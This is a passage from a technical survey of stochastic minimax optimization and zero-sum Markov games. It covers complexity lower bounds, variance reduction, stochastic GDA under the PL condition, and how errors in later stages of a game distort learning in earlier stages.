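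Better methods exist for both cases. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPDE, which combines a slowly moving centre for x with an extragradient step and momentum for the maximiser. Each iteration draws a fresh batch at each of three points: the current point, the trial point and the new point. SPDE's complexity is κε⁻⁴ with strong concavity and ε⁻⁶ without, the same as an earlier nested method called SAPD+. In the concave case, it reaches joint stationarity, an easier target, with complexity ε⁻⁵.

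### Using the same example twice

Variance reduction exploits the fact that two nearby points have similar gradients on the same example. Write z for the pair (x, y) and G(z; ξ) for the gradient on example ξ. The method keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and updates it by

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + G(zₜ; ξₜ) − G(zₜ₋₁; ξₜ).

Both gradients use the same example, so most of the noise cancels. If each example's gradient were the true gradient plus a fixed offset, the cancellation would be complete. In general the new error is proportional to the distance moved, provided that

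E‖G(z; ξ) − G(z′; ξ)‖² ≤ L²‖z − z′‖².

This assumption, called mean-squared or averaged smoothness, is stronger than smoothness of f, which doesn't constrain individual examples. The small errors still accumulate, so the method has to start from a good estimate, usually computed from a large batch, and bring in fresh information during the run.

With strong concavity, variance reduction lowers the number of gradients needed from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³ in ε. SREDA, an early nested method, needs κ³ε⁻³ gradients, while variance-reduced SPDE needs κ^(3/2)ε⁻³. Without strong concavity, variance-reduced SPDE still needs ε⁻⁶ gradients to reach stationarity of Φ.

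### A function that reveals one coordinate at a time

A lower bound means that for every method in some class, there is a function on which the method needs at least a certain number of gradients. Researchers prove a lower bound by building a function for which each gradient provides as little information as possible.

The standard construction, by Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, is a function H of variables u₁, …, u_T, all starting at zero. At the start, H has a nonzero slope only in u₁. The slope in u₂ is zero until u₁ has moved past ½, the slope in u₃ is zero until u₂ has moved past ½, and so on. A method is called zero-respecting if it moves a variable away from zero only after computing a gradient with a nonzero slope in that variable. GDA, extragradient and their usual momentum versions are all zero-respecting. Such a method can reach at most one new variable per gradient, so it needs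 at least T gradients to reach u_T.

Until then it can't have finished, because the gradient of H is longer than 1 wherever u_T = 0. The smoothness constant ℓ of H does not depend on T, and H falls by at most a constant times T from the start to its minimum. The rescaled function

(ε²ℓ/L) H(Lu/(εℓ))

is L-smooth, and its gradient is longer than ε until the method reaches the last variable. Its total drop is of order ε²T/L. If the drop may be at most Δ, the chain can have on the order of LΔ/ε² links, and no zero-respecting method can find an ε-stationary point faster than that. Gradient descent achieves this order on ordinary smooth functions.

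Noise lets the adversary hide each link. Suppose the objective has slope g in the next variable. The stochastic gradient for that variable equals g/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so it is correct on average and has variance of about g²/p. When g is of order ε, the adversary can choose p of order ε²/σ², so finding each link takes about σ²/ε² stochastic gradients. The total becomes LΔσ²/ε⁴. If σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each link takes about 10,000 stochastic gradients.

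### Lifting the chain into a game

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, turn this hard minimisation problem into a harder game. They give the chain to the maximiser and tie the maximiser's position to the minimiser's:

f(x, y) = αH(βy) − (ν/2)‖y − γx‖².

A single link shows the effect. Replace the chain by a constant slope s and let ν = μ, so that f(x, y) = sy − (μ/2)(y − γx)² for single numbers x and y. The best response is y = γx + s/μ, which gives

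Φ(x) = γsx + s²/(2μ).

The slope of Φ is γ times the maximiser's slope s. The curvature of f in x is −μγ², so L-smoothness allows γ to be of order √κ. With γ this large, Φ has slope ε when the maximiser's slope is only about ε/√κ. Detecting a slope √κ times smaller takes κ times as many samples. With κ = 100, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each link takes about a million gradients instead of 10,000.

The minimiser's own slope doesn't help, since it depends only on the tie between x and y, not on the chain. In the full construction, ν is slightly larger than μ, so the tie outweighs the curvature of the chain and f stays strongly concave in y. The number of links is still of order LΔ/ε², so every zero-respecting method needs at least order κLΔσ²/ε⁴ gradients. The best earlier bound had κ^(1/3) in place of κ. The new bound matches the upper bounds of SAPD+ and SPDE.

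For methods that may use an example more than once, Zhang, Wu and Yang prove a lower bound of order κ^(3/2)σε⁻³ when ε is below about σ/√κ, which is 0.1 for κ = 100 and σ = 1. The variance-reduced method SPDE matches this order. For larger ε, the lower bound is of order κσ²ε⁻⁴, and variance reduction can't improve the order.

### Removing the restriction on the method

A method that is not zero-respecting could bypass the chain by setting every variable to a nonzero value at once. In *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by hiding the chain's directions in a high-dimensional space. They hide the directions for x and y separately because mixing the two would destroy concavity in y. They also make each link exactly flat below a threshold, so a query that overlaps slightly with a hidden direction reveals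 nothing.

Their bound holds for every randomised algorithm that receives a fresh sample at each query. To reach ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε with probability ⅔, the number of gradients has to be, up to logarithms,

√κLΔ/ε² + κLΔσ²/ε⁴ + κ²σ²/ε² + √κ log(G/(ε√κ)),

where G bounds the maximiser's slope at the start and the last term counts as zero when the logarithm is negative. A matching algorithm shows that this is also enough. Colombo, an automated research system at Peking University that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all the research.

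The first two terms are the exact and the noisy chain. The third is the cost of checking the answer, and it arises even in a game with one variable per player:

f(x, y) = Lxy − μy²/2 + sy.

Here Φ(x) = (Lx + s)²/(2μ), with slope κ(Lx + s). Suppose s is either 2ε/κ or −2ε/κ. No x is ε-stationary for both values, so the method has to determine which value s has. The gradients of the two games differ by only 4ε/κ everywhere, and detecting that difference under noise takes on the order of κ²σ²/ε² samples.

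The third term matters at low accuracy. With L = Δ = σ = 1 and κ = 100, and ignoring constants, it is 250,000 at ε = 0.2, while the second term is 62,500. At ε = 0.01 the third is 100 million and the second is 10 billion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm incurs the third term only once, because it uses rough solutions of the maximiser's problem while it makes progress on Φ and refines a single one at the end.

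The last term comes from a bad starting point for the maximiser. It grows only logarithmically in G, but if G is unbounded, no single finite number of gradients is enough for every dimension, even without noise. The adversary can place a source at the far end of a chain of the maximiser's variables and hide whether its sign is plus or minus. The source's effect on the slope of Φ decays exponentially along the chain, but the adversary can compensate by making the source larger.

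### Games that are only concave in y

Letting μ go to zero, so that κ grows without limit, moves the maximiser's best responses outside the bounded set Y, and shrinking the game to fit them back in weakens the bound for concave games. Wu and Gu instead build a new chain, inserting a path of N maximiser variables between each pair of neighbouring minimiser variables, with each variable on the path tied only to the next. Information has to pass along the whole path before the minimiser can reach its next variable.

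The diameter D of Y limits the path length N to order LD/ε. The drop Δ again allows about LΔ/ε² minimiser variables. Multiplying the two gives L²DΔε⁻³, the lower bound for deterministic zero-respecting methods. The moving-centre extragradient method of Zhang, Xu and So matches this bound. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* proves a lower bound of the same order in ε for arbitrary first-order algorithms.

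When gradients are noisy, the adversary uses the noise to hide the links of each path. A slope spread over N links is only about ε/√N at each link, so finding each one takes about Nσ²/ε² samples. There are about N·LΔ/ε² links, for a total of order L³D²Δσ²ε⁻⁶ samples. This is Wu and Gu's lower bound for stochastic zero-respecting methods, and it matches SAPD+ and SPDE.

Their bound left open whether variance reduction could do better, as it does under strong concavity. Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, prove that it can't for zero-respecting methods. In each round, a method may evaluate any finite number of points on the same random example, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results. Even with this access and mean-squared smoothness, these methods need on the order of ε⁻⁶ rounds, each using at least one gradient.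 The variance-reduced SPDE therefore already has the best possible exponent in this class.

All these lower bounds describe the worst case, and the chains used to prove them need many variables. Zhang, Wu and Yang leave open whether comparable bounds hold in a fixed or low dimension. Neural networks have enough parameters to contain such a chain, but there is no evidence that a typical training problem resembles one.

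### Stochastic GDA is not optimal under the PL condition

The lower bounds above apply to whole classes of methods. Ha's theorem of October 2026 asks how well stochastic GDA itself can do if the user tunes it perfectly. It covers simultaneous and alternating updates with a fixed step-size ratio r and step sizes that never increase. On games that satisfy the PL condition in y, the best possible cost is of order

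κ²LΔε⁻² + κ⁴LΔσ²ε⁻⁴.

This lower bound matches the upper bound, so no choice of ratio or schedule within this family can improve on it. In particular, decreasing step sizes achieve no better order than a well-chosen constant step size. Batches don't help either, because a batch of m divides σ² by m but requires m times as many gradient samples per step.

The proof needs a different hard game for each range of ratios. If r is below a constant times κ², players can stay on the cycle from Ha's earlier example, even without noise. For higher ratios, Ha combines the long corridor, which punishes small steps, with a game in which noise pushes x off course:

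g(z; a, b) = Lza − (L/(2κ))[a² + (a + b + δ)²].

The minimiser controls z and the maximiser controls a and b. The maximiser can cancel the shift δ by choosing b = −a − δ, so Φ(z) = Lκz²/2 whatever δ is. But suppose all three variables are zero when a positive shift appears. Gradient ascent lowers both a and b, and while a is negative, the minimiser raises z away from its optimum. Eventually b reaches −δ and a returns to zero, but by then z has moved by about κδ/r. Because the minimiser is slow, z takes about r/κ² times as long to return as it took to move away.

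Noise creates the shift through one more maximiser variable, q. The shift depends on q as

δ(q) = √κ η_yσ sin²(πq/(2η_yσ)).

At q = 0 the slope of this function is zero, so an exact gradient step never moves q. A noisy slope of ±σ moves q to ±η_yσ, where δ is at its maximum and its slope is zero again. One noisy step therefore leaves a permanent shift of √κ η_yσ. Ha gives each step its own copy of this game, so the effects add up to an average squared gradient of order κ⁴Lη_xσ², which matches the floor in the upper bound.

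The corridor contributes a term of at least order Δ/(η_xT). Larger steps reduce this term but raise the floor, and the product of the two is κ⁴LΔσ²/T for any step size. The larger of the two is therefore at least κ²σ√(LΔ/T). Setting this bound equal to ε² and solving for T gives the noise term in the theorem.

Smoothed GDA needs only κLΔε⁻² + κ²LΔσ²ε⁻⁴ on the same class of games. With κ = 100, its noise term is 10,000 times smaller. Its slow variable, the centre, averages x over time, so short-lived errors in x largely cancel out. The method also doesn't need large batches.

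The comparison is limited because smoothed GDA needs extra iterations at the end to turn its output into a stationary point of Φ, and these are negligible only when ε² is below about LΔ/(κ² log κ). For κ = 100 and L = Δ = 1, that means ε below roughly 0.005, ignoring constants. Ha's theorem also doesn't cover step sizes that rise or change sign during the run, such as those of Shugart and Altschuler.

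It also doesn't apply to games that are concave in y, because the sin² term is not concave. The κ⁴ can't carry over unchanged to strongly concave games, because Lin and colleagues reach κ³ there with large batches. Nobody has yet found the exact complexity of stochastic GDA on those games.

The table lists the number of stochastic gradient evaluations needed to make Φ, or its Moreau envelope, ε-stationary. It omits constants, logarithms, σ and lower-order terms in 1/ε. Every strongly concave game satisfies the PL condition, so the lower bound for strongly concave games also applies to noisy PL games. For noisy PL games, the best known upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of κ.

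| Setting | Plain GDA | Best method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave in y, exact gradients | κ²ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² | √κ ε⁻² |
| PL in y, exact gradients | κ²ε⁻² | κε⁻² | κε⁻² |
| Concave in y, exact gradients | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |
| Strongly concave in y, noisy gradients | κ³ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| Strongly concave in y, noisy, with variance reduction | does not use it | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ |
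| PL in y, noisy gradients | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ | κ²ε⁻⁴ | κε⁻⁴ |
| Concave in y, noisy gradients | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Concave in y, noisy, with variance reduction | does not use it | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |

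## How error in a later stage reaches earlier stages

The convergence rates so far apply to a fixed function f. In a game with several stages, the early players' payoff changes while the later players learn, and larger batches at the early stage don't correct the resulting errors.

### Backward induction

At each stage h = 1, ..., H, the game is in some state s. The minimiser chooses an action a, the maximiser chooses an action b, the maximiser receives a payoff r_h(s, a, b) from the minimiser, and the game moves to a new state, possibly at random. A debate has roughly this form, since how good an opening argument is depends on the rebuttals that follow. The game is called a Markov game if the current state contains everything about the past that matters.

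Backward induction solves such a game from the end. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, set the value after the last stage to zero and define all earlier values backwards from there. They also allow for uncertainty about how the state changes. Without it, the definitions are

Q_h(s, a, b) = r_h(s, a, b) + the average of V_{h+1}(s′) over the next state s′

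V_h(s) = the value of the matrix game with payoffs Q_h(s, a, b).

V_{h+1} is the continuation value. It is zero at the last stage, so Q_H equals r_H and the players face an ordinary matrix game in each state. Solving these games gives V_H, which completes the payoffs of stage H − 1, and the same step is repeated back to the first stage. The resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means they are in equilibrium from every state onwards, including states that equilibrium play never reaches.

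Players who learn all stages at once don't know V_{h+1}, so they use the value of current play in the later stages instead. In the earlier example of matching pennies with an outside option, this substitution reversed the sign of the early slope.

An early player can try to anticipate how later players will react. In *Solving Structured Hierarchical Games Using Differential Backward Induction*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2021) compute gradients from the last level of a hierarchy back to the first, and each earlier player's gradient includes the effect of that player's move on the later players' best responses. For f(x, y) = xy − y²/2, the corrected slope in x is y + (x − y) = x, which equals the slope of Φ even when y has not reached its best response. But the derivation assumes that later players are already at a local best response, and the formula divides by the curvature of their objectives,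 which is zero in a bilinear stage. The method also has no general convergence guarantee, because players at the same level update simultaneously and may never settle.

### Errors in value add up

Suppose the payoffs of two matrix games differ by at most e in every entry. A strategy that limits the minimiser's loss to V in one game limits it to V + e in the other, because no payoff changes by more than e. The second game's value is therefore at most e above the first's. Swapping the games gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most e. Averaging over the next state can't increase the error either.

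Now suppose that the learned value at each stage is within ε of the exact value for that stage's current payoffs. If e_h is the largest value error at stage h, then

e_h ≤ ε + e_{h+1}, with e_{H+1} = 0,

so e_h is at most (H − h + 1)ε. With ten stages and ε = 0.01, the nine later stages can shift a continuation value at the first stage by 0.09. That is enough to hide a first-stage option with an advantage of 0.05. If the errors have opposite signs for the two options, 0.003 per stage is already enough, since 2 × 9 × 0.003 = 0.054. These are worst cases. Nine independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to only about 0.03.

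*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013) extended error bounds from single-player decision problems to zero-sum Markov games. If a game has no last stage and future payoffs are discounted by a factor γ per stage, the inequality becomes e ≤ ε + γe, so the error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99.

A similar sum limits how much a player can lose to the best possible opponent. In *Policy Optimization for Markov Games*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) measure how much more than the stage's equilibrium value a player can lose by using a given strategy at stage h, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. If this excess loss is at most ε_h at every stage, the player loses at most ε₁ + … + ε_H more than the equilibrium value over the whole game. The proof again uses backward induction. Replacing the actual continuation values with the equilibrium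 ones changes the payoffs at stage h by at most the sum for the later stages, and the stage-h strategy adds at most ε_h.

### Why strategies are more fragile than values

A test game from Zhang, Liu and colleagues has two stages, with two actions per player in each. The maximiser receives 0.1 if the players' choices match in the first stage and 1 if they match in the second. Each of the four pairs of first-stage choices leads to its own copy of the second stage, which has an equilibrium value of 0.5. Adding this value to the first-stage reward gives the maximiser 0.6 for a first-stage match and 0.5 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose each first-stage action half the time, and the whole game has a value of 0.55.

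Suppose that current play is worth less than 0.5 in the copy that follows when both players choose their first action. The equilibrium of the first stage then changes as follows.

| Error in that continuation value | Value of the first stage | Maximiser's probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0.533 | 0.67 |
| −0.09 | 0.509 | 0.91 |
| −0.11 | 0.500 | 0 |

The value changes by less than 0.01 between the last two rows, but the maximiser's strategy changes almost completely. At an error of −0.1, the first action yields 0.5 against either reply, and at errors below that it is worse than the second action whatever the opponent does. A small error can reverse a best choice whenever two options are nearly tied.

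Such a reversal does little harm in itself, because a strategy that is optimal for payoffs with errors of at most e concedes at most 2e more than an optimal strategy would under the true payoffs. But the reversal can send the players into different later states, and so change what they practise.

The strategies can also be wrong when the value is correct. In matching pennies, if one player chooses heads and tails with equal probability, the expected payoff equals the game's value even if the other always chooses heads. Zhou and Wei therefore note that their guarantee, which compares values, doesn't show that the strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

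An entropy bonus makes strategies respond more smoothly to changes in the continuation values. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) measures the distance to the equilibrium of the game with the bonus, using a divergence that behaves like a squared distance. With step size η and a bonus of strength τ, an error of δ in the continuation values adds at most order ηδ²/τ to this divergence per step, while the bonus removes a fraction of about ητ of it. These effects balance when the divergence is of order (δ/τ)², so the probabilities are off by order δ/τ. With τ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the continuation values can still change the strategies substantially.

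### Circling in the later stage

Suppose the minimiser can enter a subgame worth v + xy or stay out and pay c. If p is the probability of entering, the payoff is

F = p(v + xy) + (1 − p)c,

and the slope in p is v − c + xy. In equilibrium x and y are zero, so the minimiser should enter if v is below c. But under GDA with equal speeds the later players circle the origin. At radius r they are at x = r cos t and y = r sin t, so xy = (r²/2) sin 2t. The first-stage slope therefore changes sign, four times per turn, whenever |v − c| is below r²/2.

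If v = 0, c = 0.05 and r = 0.5, entering is better by 0.05, but xy swings between −0.125 and 0.125, so the slope has the wrong sign 37% of the time. If the later players use simultaneous updates with finite steps, r grows, so r²/2 eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

The swings average out if the first stage learns slowly. Let p move at speed α relative to the later players, and suppose for now that they learn at full speed whatever p is. Since xy averages to zero over a turn, p moves by 2πα(c − v) per turn, which is the right direction. With α = 0.1, p gains 0.031 per turn and wobbles by about 0.006 either way. With α = 10, p reaches 1 quickly but falls back to 0.43 twice per turn. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) uses the same idea in games with many stages, with smaller learning rates for earlier stages.

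Moving p slowly doesn't remove a lasting bias, and alternating updates produce one even in this simple game. They conserve x² + y² − ηxy, so the players move around an ellipse stretched along the line x = y, where xy is positive. If the first stage uses the payoff measured after both later players have moved, the average of xy is about ηr²/4 instead of zero. With η = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is about 0.006. If c exceeds v by less than this, the minimiser learns to stay out, however slowly p moves. The bias comes from when the payoff is measured. After x moves but before y does, the average is about −ηr²/4, so the mean of the two measurements is unbiased.

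Entropy bonuses cause another lasting bias. With two actions and τ = 0.01, the bonus can shift a stage's payoff by up to τ log 2, or 0.007. Over nine later stages, these shifts can add up to 0.062, which is again more than an advantage of 0.05. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) finds the same accumulation in games without a last stage. The players choose actions by softmax, which gives every action some probability, and the resulting bias is larger than in a matrix game by a factor that depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

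### A two-stage experiment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran several learning rules on their two-stage game, including independent natural policy gradient, in which each player multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales. The first stage used the value of the latest second-stage play, with no averaging. The four copies of the second stage started at different points of their cycles, where they were worth 0.63, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.37. These differences are larger than the 0.1 at stake in the first stage.

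In a run of ten million steps, the second-stage strategies approached equilibrium at about the same rate as under a similar method that updates values slowly. The first-stage strategies approached equilibrium only with slow updates. Without slow updates, their distance from equilibrium oscillated around a nonzero level. Averaged over a run of a million steps, the maximiser's first-stage probability of playing the first action was about 0.52, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium.

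Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that correlation between the two stages' cycles causes this bias. That is plausible, because a player's first-stage slope multiplies the opponent's current probabilities by the continuation values, and the product of two quantities that each average zero can have a nonzero average. For example, sin t averages zero, but its square averages ½. So if the opponent's strategy and the continuation values rise and fall together, the average slope is wrong even if both averages are right. They also left open whether the unaveraged method converges.

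### How long a correction takes to travel back

Slow value updates damp the swings, but they also delay the effect of progress in later stages. Suppose that at every step, each stage replaces a share ρ of its value estimate with a fresh one based on the next stage's estimate. If the players solve each stage's current matrix game exactly, they add no error of their own, and in the worst case the errors follow

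e_h(t + 1) = (1 − ρ)e_h(t) + ρe_{h+1}(t).

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for players who are still learning. The value error at one stage is at most a weighted average of past errors at the next stage, plus a term for how far the next stage's players fall short of their best fixed strategy.

If all errors start at 1 and there is no error beyond the last stage, the last stage's error after t steps is (1 − ρ)^t, which halves in about 69 steps for ρ = 0.01. More generally, the error e_h(t) at stage h of H is exactly the probability of getting at most H − h heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With ten stages and the same ρ, the first stage's error halves after about 970 steps, when the probability of at least ten heads reaches one half.

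| Steps | Error at stage 10 | Error at stage 5 | Error at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 1,500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Each extra stage adds about 1/ρ steps, or 100 here. After 500 steps the last stage is almost finished, but the first stage's error has fallen by only 3%. So a flat learning curve at an early stage doesn't prove that learning has failed there.

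A larger ρ shortens the delay but lets more of the oscillation through. If the later players circle with step size 0.1, xy repeats about every 31 steps. One stage of averaging with ρ = 0.01 reduces this oscillation to 5% of its size. With ρ = 0.1, the first of ten stages halves its error in about 97 steps, but each stage passes on 47% of the oscillation. A lasting bias passes through at full size for every ρ.

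The same recursion appears in a complete learning algorithm by Ma, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games*. Their games have N players who interact in pairs, and two-player zero-sum games are a special case. The averaging rate is ρ = ητ, and an extra term accounts for imperfect strategies at the next stage. Their bound on the value error at stage h is a constant times

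(1 − ητ)^t (t + H − h + 1)^(2(H−h)+230N).

The first factor is the same for all stages, but the exponent in the second factor grows with a stage's distance from the end. The exact solution of the simple recursion has the same structure, with a polynomial of degree H − h in t. The 230N makes the bound enormous until t is very large, so the bound is of little use for short runs.

The delay can be long in this algorithm because τ has to be small for the solution to be close to a true equilibrium. With two players and ten stages, the theorem allows η up to 1/80. With η = 1/80 and τ = 0.01, ρ is 0.000125, and under the simple recursion the first stage takes about 77,000 steps to halve its error.

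### When delays multiply

In the recursion, each stage adds a fixed delay. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of states on which the delays compound instead. It has a single player, so no opponent causes the trouble. The player's probabilities come from a softmax of adjustable scores, and the slope in an action's score is proportional to

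(how often the player visits the state) × (the action's current probability) × (the action's advantage).

An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of current play in that state. In most states of the chain, the best action leads towards states nearer the end. The player acts badly in those later states at first, so this action has a lower advantage than an alternative with an immediate reward of about half of what is possible. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the best action's probability until play in the later states improves. By then the probability is tiny, and it recovers slowly because the slope is multiplied by it. Until it recovers, the best actions in states further from the end keep losing probability.

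Li, Wei and colleagues prove that the time to learn a state is at least on the order of the 1.5 power of the time to learn the state two places nearer the end. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places earlier takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places before that at least 5.6 million. No state has more than three actions. The gradients are exact and the player starts in every state equally often, so neither noise nor a lack of visits explains the delay. Natural policy gradient, whose updates don't include the action's current probability, needs a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of states in such single-player problems.

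### Stages that the players seldom reach

In the entry game, F has slope py in x and px in y. So if the minimiser enters only 1% of the time, the later players learn at 1% of their normal speed, and at p = 0 they stop learning. The visit frequency in the softmax formula has the same effect. Methods that learn values from experience can also leave unvisited states unchanged. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021), each step updates only the current state's value estimate.

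An early mistake can therefore become permanent. Take the entry game again with v = 0, c = 0.05 and r = 0.5, but now let the later players learn only when the minimiser enters. They still circle, but at speed p. Write φ for their angle around the circle, so that

dp/dt = α(0.05 − 0.125 sin 2φ), dφ/dt = p.

Dividing one equation by the other gives p dp = α(0.05 − 0.125 sin 2φ) dφ, so the change in p²/2 depends only on the angles at the start and end. Over each stretch of the circle where the slope has the wrong sign, p²/2 falls by about 0.057α. If p is below 0.34√α when such a stretch begins, p reaches zero before the stretch ends. The later players then stop moving and the subgame keeps looking worse than it is, so the minimiser stays out forever.

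With equal speeds (α = 1), the minimiser ends up locked out if p is below 0.34 at the start of a bad stretch. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.11. If α is above about 8.8, the minimiser ends up locked out whatever the starting p, even p = 1. But when the later players practised regardless of p, a minimiser with α = 10 always recovered.

A perfect maximiser wouldn't remove this trap. F is linear in y, but the product pxy makes it nonconvex in p and x together, so this is a nonconvex-concave game. If y lies between −1 and 1, the primal function is

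Φ(p, x) = pv + (1 − p)c + p|x|.

When p = 0 and |x| > c − v, changing x has no effect on Φ, and a small increase in p raises Φ. Every such point is therefore stationary, although Φ is lower at p = 1 and x = 0. The convergence theorems for nonconvex-concave games guarantee only a stationary point, so they do not rule out a minimiser that never enters a subgame worth entering.

An average can also hide a large error in a rarely visited state. Suppose the players reach some state in 1% of training games, but a new opponent can steer the game there every time. An average training error of 0.01 could then come from an error of 1 in that state alone. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022) describe this mismatch with concentrability coefficients in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The coefficients depend on the largest ratio between how often any strategies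 could reach a state and how often that state occurs in the training distribution. The ratio for the state above is 100. Error bounds grow with these coefficients, which stay moderate only if training covers the states broadly.

### When the early stage still learns

Errors in later stages can't reverse the early stage's preference between two actions if one is better by a large enough margin. In the entry game with r = 0.5, raising the penalty for staying out from 0.05 to 0.2 keeps the slope in p between −0.325 and −0.075, so p always rises, even if the later players circle forever. In the ten-stage example with errors of 0.01 per stage, two continuation values can each be wrong by 0.09 in opposite directions, so the errors can't reverse a first-stage advantage above 0.18.

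An error that is equal across the early player's options does no harm either, because the choice depends only on the differences between them. For example, if the minimiser must enter the subgame through one of two entrances, which add 0.1 and 0.2 to the payoff, the difference is 0.1 whatever xy is. Similarly, if all four pairs of first-stage choices in the game of Zhang, Liu and colleagues led to the same copy of the second stage, its swings would add the same amount to all four payoffs. Such a shift does not affect projected gradient steps or multiplicative updates on probabilities, so the players would learn the first stage as if it were a separate game with payoffs of 0.1 and 0. In the actual experiment, the second-stage swings disturb the first stage because the four copies are at different points of their cycles.

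## Methods that let earlier stages learn while later ones settle

Several methods keep unfinished learning in later stages from distorting learning in earlier ones. The players can finish learning the later stages first, one player can learn much faster than the other, or both can learn at the same speed from slowly averaged continuation values. Most of the theorems about these methods concern zero-sum Markov games, the standard model of staged play, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

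A player's policy in such a game gives its action probabilities in every state. Some Markov games end after H stages. In the others, discounting future payoffs by a factor γ per stage has the same effect as ending the game with probability 1 − γ after each stage. With γ = 0.99, a game that ends this way lasts 100 stages on average. Shapley proved that discounted games have a value, so it doesn't matter which player commits to a policy first.

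### Why the whole game is not convex-concave

A single stage with fixed continuation values is a matrix game, so its payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but the payoff of the whole game isn't, because a player's probabilities in different stages multiply. Suppose the minimiser goes through door A or door B, then has to choose the key with the same letter, and loses 1 for the wrong key. Always choosing A loses nothing, and so does always choosing B. But the average of these two policies takes the wrong key half the time, so its expected loss is ½. The loss is therefore not convex in the minimiser's policy, since a convex function can't be higher halfway between two minima.

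For the same reason, players can't average their policies over a run, as they can in a matrix game. In the example, the average policy is not stationary, because choosing key A more often behind door A lowers the loss. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the proofs for averages depend on convexity. They use a weaker property, gradient dominance, which limits how far a player can be from its best reply when its slope is small. The property requires play to reach every relevant state, which rules out the trap of a subgame that nobody enters.

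### Finishing the later stages first

If the game has a last stage, the players can follow backward induction literally, freezing each stage's values before they start learning the preceding stage. The errors from the stages then at worst add up, but the players can't start learning the first stage until they have finished all the others.

A discounted game has no last stage to start from. Zhao and colleagues describe and build on a scheme that Perolat and colleagues proposed for such games in 2015. The scheme starts with a guess v of every state's value and repeats two steps.

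- In the greedy step, the players solve one matrix game per state, with payoffs equal to the immediate payoff plus γ times v at the next state.
- In the iteration step, they update v using the policies they have just found.

In the simplest version, each round sets v to the value of each matrix game, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99.

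If the solver makes errors, the classical bound depends on the largest error in any state. Perolat and colleagues instead bounded the loss in terms of average errors, which a learner can estimate from samples. Their bound also contains a concentrability coefficient, which measures how far play can drift from the training distribution. In one version, the drift after m − 1 steps has weight (1 − γ)²mγ^(m−1). These weights sum to one, and for γ = 0.99 the average m is 199, so training has to cover states that play reaches only after hundreds of stages.

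Zhao and colleagues carry out both steps with policy gradients. With exact gradients, one player's loss against the best opponent exceeds the game's value by order 1/T after T iterations, up to logarithmic factors. With N samples, the bound becomes 1/√T + N^(−1/4).

### One fast player and one slow player

Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the inner loop by applying two-timescale GDA to the full policies. In each episode, both players follow their current policies with a small amount of random exploration. Each player then estimates its gradient by multiplying its total payoff by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. This estimate is correct on average. The minimiser takes a small projected step down the gradient, and the maximiser takes a larger one up. Neither player needs to see the other's actions.

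The method uses different learning speeds for the two players, but not for different stages. The fast maximiser stays close to its best response in every state, in both early and late stages. The minimiser's objective is therefore close to Φ, a fixed function of its own policy, and continuation values change only about as fast as the minimiser does.

For a target accuracy ε, the theorem sets η_x to order ε^10.5 and η_y to order ε⁶. Ignoring constants, the maximiser's step size is about 32,000 times the minimiser's at ε = 0.1 and a billion times at ε = 0.01. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and the inverse of the smallest stopping probability. Zhao and colleagues report that this number scales with accuracy as ε^(−12.5), so the bound grows by a factor of about three trillion when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

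The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the run. The players must also agree beforehand which of them will be slow. But the theorem's coverage condition is weaker than concentrability. It depends on how often play visits each state when one player best-responds to the other, while concentrability considers every possible pair of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which the theorem's measure of coverage is finite and the concentrability measure is infinite.

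### Averaging the continuation values

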